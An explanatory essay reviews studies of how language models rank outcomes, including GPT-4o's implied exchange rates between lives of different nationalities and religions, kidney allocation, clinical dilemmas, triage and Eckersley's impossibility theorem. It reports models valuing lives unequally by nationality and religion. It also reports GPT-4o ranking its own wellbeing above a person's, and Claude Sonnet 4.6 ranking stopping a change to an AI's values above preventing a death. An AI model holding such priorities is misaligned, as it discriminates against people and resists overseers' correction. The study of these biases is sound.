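Answers from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They also implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a follow-up by Arctotherium that used a similar method, puts the gap between Nigerian and American lives in the GPT-4o results at about 20 to 1. GPT-4o's answers also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

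Mazeika and colleagues argue that these are more than scattered biases, because the larger models' choices were mostly consistent. Choices are inconsistent if a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were inconsistent in this way. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

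The answers are consistent, which makes them hard to dismiss as noise. But a model that always breaks ties in the same direction would also give consistent answers, so the order of the countries could be stable even if the ten-to-one figure means very little.

### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

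The order of the options mattered in close cases. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a neutral answer. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices much better. The correction is sensible, but the need for it shows that the prompt forced an answer where the model had little basis for one.

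In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, it chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers implied unequal values for lives in different countries.

This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that GPT-4o has a settled view about whose life is worth more. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues had also warned that asking a model outright may produce a denial of any preference. A manager who says all applicants are equal but hires from one group whenever two are tied still has a bias that matters. The practical question is how often a model would have to break such a tie, as it would with one ventilator and two similar patients.

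A model's answers might also reflect which outcome would be more welcome news, because the prompt is about which state of the world is preferable, not which people should be left to die. Someone could be happier to hear of a rescue in a country where rescues are rare without thinking that lives there are worth more.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. They used 50 outcomes and asked each question in five settings: with no context, or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices and could reason briefly before each one.

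The overall order of outcomes changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, and nuclear war ranked low in all of them. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the order of outcomes about human lives was among the least stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The price of a life in money varied by a factor of 1.89. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing one death when the task was a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other three settings.

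Taking the highest and lowest of five measurements exaggerates the spread, and two settings usually differed by a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also defined an exchange rate as one utility divided by another, which can change greatly when the second is close to zero. Their ratios therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's ten to one. Still, the study is good evidence that a model has no single exchange rate. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital that tested a model in one setting could get different priorities in another.

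### Kidneys and the missing minority

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of nine models with those people gave to the same cases in an earlier study. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Each scenario had one kidney and two patients, who could differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many relatives depended on them. Nine of the 14 scenarios varied only one of these, and the other five required a trade-off. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

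Like most people, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependants, whereas most people favoured the one with more. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models also favoured the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but their choices diverged from people's when the patients also differed in age or drinking.

The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Averaged over the scenarios, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. The models in the published comparison departed from their own usual choice in 0.2% (Llama) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of their answers. When the researchers added a third option, such as flipping a coin, people used it but the models rarely did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though still not in the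 same cases as people.

The 17.3% measures disagreement between people, whereas the models' figures measure how often one model disagrees with itself. A single doctor asked the same question 60 times might be just as consistent. The comparison still matters because hospitals might use one model for many cases. If 60 doctors decide 60 similar cases, the kind of patient the minority favours will sometimes get the kidney, but may never get it if one model decides them all. The coin-flip result is stronger evidence about indecision because each person, like the model, could decline to choose.

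### Where doctors disagree

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models and harder cases. The test has 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Each has two medically reasonable options that favour different values: respect for the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, or justice. Language models helped to write the cases, and two doctors approved each one. Twenty-five doctors then chose an option in every case, and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, answered each case ten times.

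In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the doctors' votes. In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The models' answers did not tend to vary more where the doctors disagreed more, and the average correlation between the two was almost exactly zero.

The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each doctor and model gave to the four values. Most models fell within the doctors' range. Unlike the finding about consistency, these estimates depend on labels for which option promotes which value, and other doctors who relabelled the cases agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

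A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model used everywhere would apply the same priorities to every patient.

### The hidden cost of a missed emergency

In emergency triage, a model has to estimate how ill someone is and decide how much risk justifies a trip to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separated these two steps. It started from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released in early 2026, in which the service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital and wrongly sent about 10% of the other cases.

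The researchers gave the same written cases to GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and to versions of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers shows how the model in effect weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit. If a missed emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the patient should go to hospital whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + r). A patient with a 12% chance of an emergency should therefore go if r is 10, which gives a threshold of 9%, but stay at home if r is 5, which gives a threshold of 17%.

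GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the clear emergencies without instructions about priorities, but wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to emergency care. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, were very good at ranking patients by risk. The researchers therefore attribute much of ChatGPT Health's poor record to its unstated priorities. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits.

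A change of priorities alone should have sent more healthy patients to hospital too. The improvement suggests that the original recommendations were also inconsistent, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that priorities don't explain the whole gap. They couldn't reproduce the service itself because its instructions and safeguards are secret. The main test had only 64 emergency cases, which were variations on a smaller set of patients.

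The study does show that people can still set the objective by stating a ratio. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely. The Claude models shifted toward the stated ratios, but not far enough, and some models running without reasoning barely shifted. If nobody states a ratio, the hospital gets the model's default, and these defaults differed widely between models and even between settings of the same model.

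Instructions about moral priorities may be harder for models to follow than a cost ratio. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten fairly small models 90 dilemmas, including whether to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others. By default, nine of the ten put avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm. When given an order of priorities, several failed to follow it consistently, even when it put humans before animals and animals before robots.

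### Responsible, but not sent to the back of the queue

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families hold patients' behaviour against them. Seven of the models were tested both with and without a setting that makes them reason at length. In the test, two patients need one kidney, and only one of them has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. The models were asked whether that patient is responsible for the behaviour, for the disease and for going without a kidney. The last question was who should get the kidney, with a random choice as one of the options.

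People in an earlier study rated patients' responsibility for the harmful habit at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. The models lowered their ratings more than people did when the patient had no way of knowing the risks. Most people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, while the models mostly chose at random and rated the people's approach as unfair. Reasoning at length brought most models closer to people on responsibility but, if anything, moved them further away on allocation.

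The models may be right to leave blame out. Someone can be responsible for an illness and still have an equal claim to treatment, and the British liver score leaves blame out too. The majority's view is evidence of what people would accept, but it doesn't settle what is fair. Still, a hospital that expected a model to reflect public opinion would be surprised.

The result also seems to conflict with the earlier kidney study, which three of the same researchers co-wrote. In that study, models favoured lighter drinkers and rarely flipped a coin. The results may differ because the earlier study listed drinking as one fact in a patient's profile, which a model could treat as a medical risk, whereas the later scenarios explicitly made the patient's behaviour the reason for refusing the kidney. The two studies also tested different models. The order of the questions probably doesn't explain the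 difference, because Hosseini and colleagues got similar results when they asked each question separately.

### What a questionnaire leaves out

In all these studies, the models answered questions about invented people. In a hospital, a model would have medical records, instructions from its operator and perhaps the ability to book a bed or send a message. Any of these could change its recommendation more than the difference between a news article and a school essay did. A short dilemma about two patients also looks very much like a test. Even the answers to the open question about paintings show only what a model wrote, which may differ from what it would do if it controlled the sprinklers.

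People's answers have the same weakness, as the Moral Machine's forced choices showed. A better test would give a model a realistic job, such as preparing a list of patients to transfer, and change only the patients' nationality between runs. Better still, researchers could examine recommendations from a system already in use. The questionnaires are a useful warning about what to look for, but GPT-4o's exchange rate can't be used to estimate how many people the model would harm.

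### Why one ranking may be impossible

One response to a model's bad priorities is to replace them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played six Americans for each question. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. Using real citizens would give the result more authority, but the goal would still be a single set of utilities that ranks every outcome.

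*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. It draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of plausible conditions.

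The simplest of these proofs uses four conditions. In this invented example, a welfare of 90 represents an excellent life, and a welfare of 1 to 3 represents a life barely worth living.

| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 people at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Q | The same 100 at 91, plus 10,000 others at 1 | 19,100 | 1.9 |
| R | 10,100 people at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |
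| S | 10,100 people at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

Each condition supports one comparison:

1. Q is at least as good as P, because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q, because it is equal and improves the lives of a very large number of badly-off people. (The condition says only that some number is large enough, so suppose 10,000 is.)
3. S is better than R, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
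4. P is at least as good as S, because no number of lives barely worth living is better than a population of excellent ones.

The first three conditions imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the fourth. A system that maximises total welfare chooses S over P and violates the fourth condition. One that maximises average welfare ranks Q below P and violates the first. Any other formula that gives each population a single score must also violate at least one condition. Learning the formula from people's choices doesn't avoid this, because the result is still a complete ranking.

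The theorem applies less directly to choosing who gets a ventilator than to decisions that affect who is born, such as how much of a health budget to spend on fertility treatment. The patients who need the ventilator already exist, so a doctor choosing between them isn't choosing how many people there will be. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other aims, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but for most of them this is a conjecture.

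### Leaving the ranking unfinished

Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the system's objective. In one version, the system can treat some outcomes as incomparable. It must then leave at least two of the four comparisons unresolved. Leaving only the fourth unresolved would not work, because the other three already imply that S is better than P.

The other version gives probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. With a cycle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

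When such a system is unsure, it could ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful system with uncertain aims would be less likely to disempower people who disagree with it.

A system that can't compare two patients still has to give the ventilator to one of them, since leaving it unused is worse for both. Eckersley accepts that none of the options is ideal and that an uncertain system will sometimes violate the conditions, "at least by inaction". The defence is that it won't always sacrifice the same aim. Passing the decision to a person doesn't remove the contradiction, since people can't satisfy four incompatible conditions either.

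A hospital can still use an uncertain ranking to identify which decisions need a person's attention. If a system acts alone only when one option leads by at least 20 percentage points, it would act at 70% to 30% and call a doctor at 55% to 45%. This works only if the probabilities reflect how contested the case is. If the hospital estimated them by asking one of Chandak and colleagues' models the same question ten times, the system would rarely call anyone, even in cases that split the doctors almost evenly.
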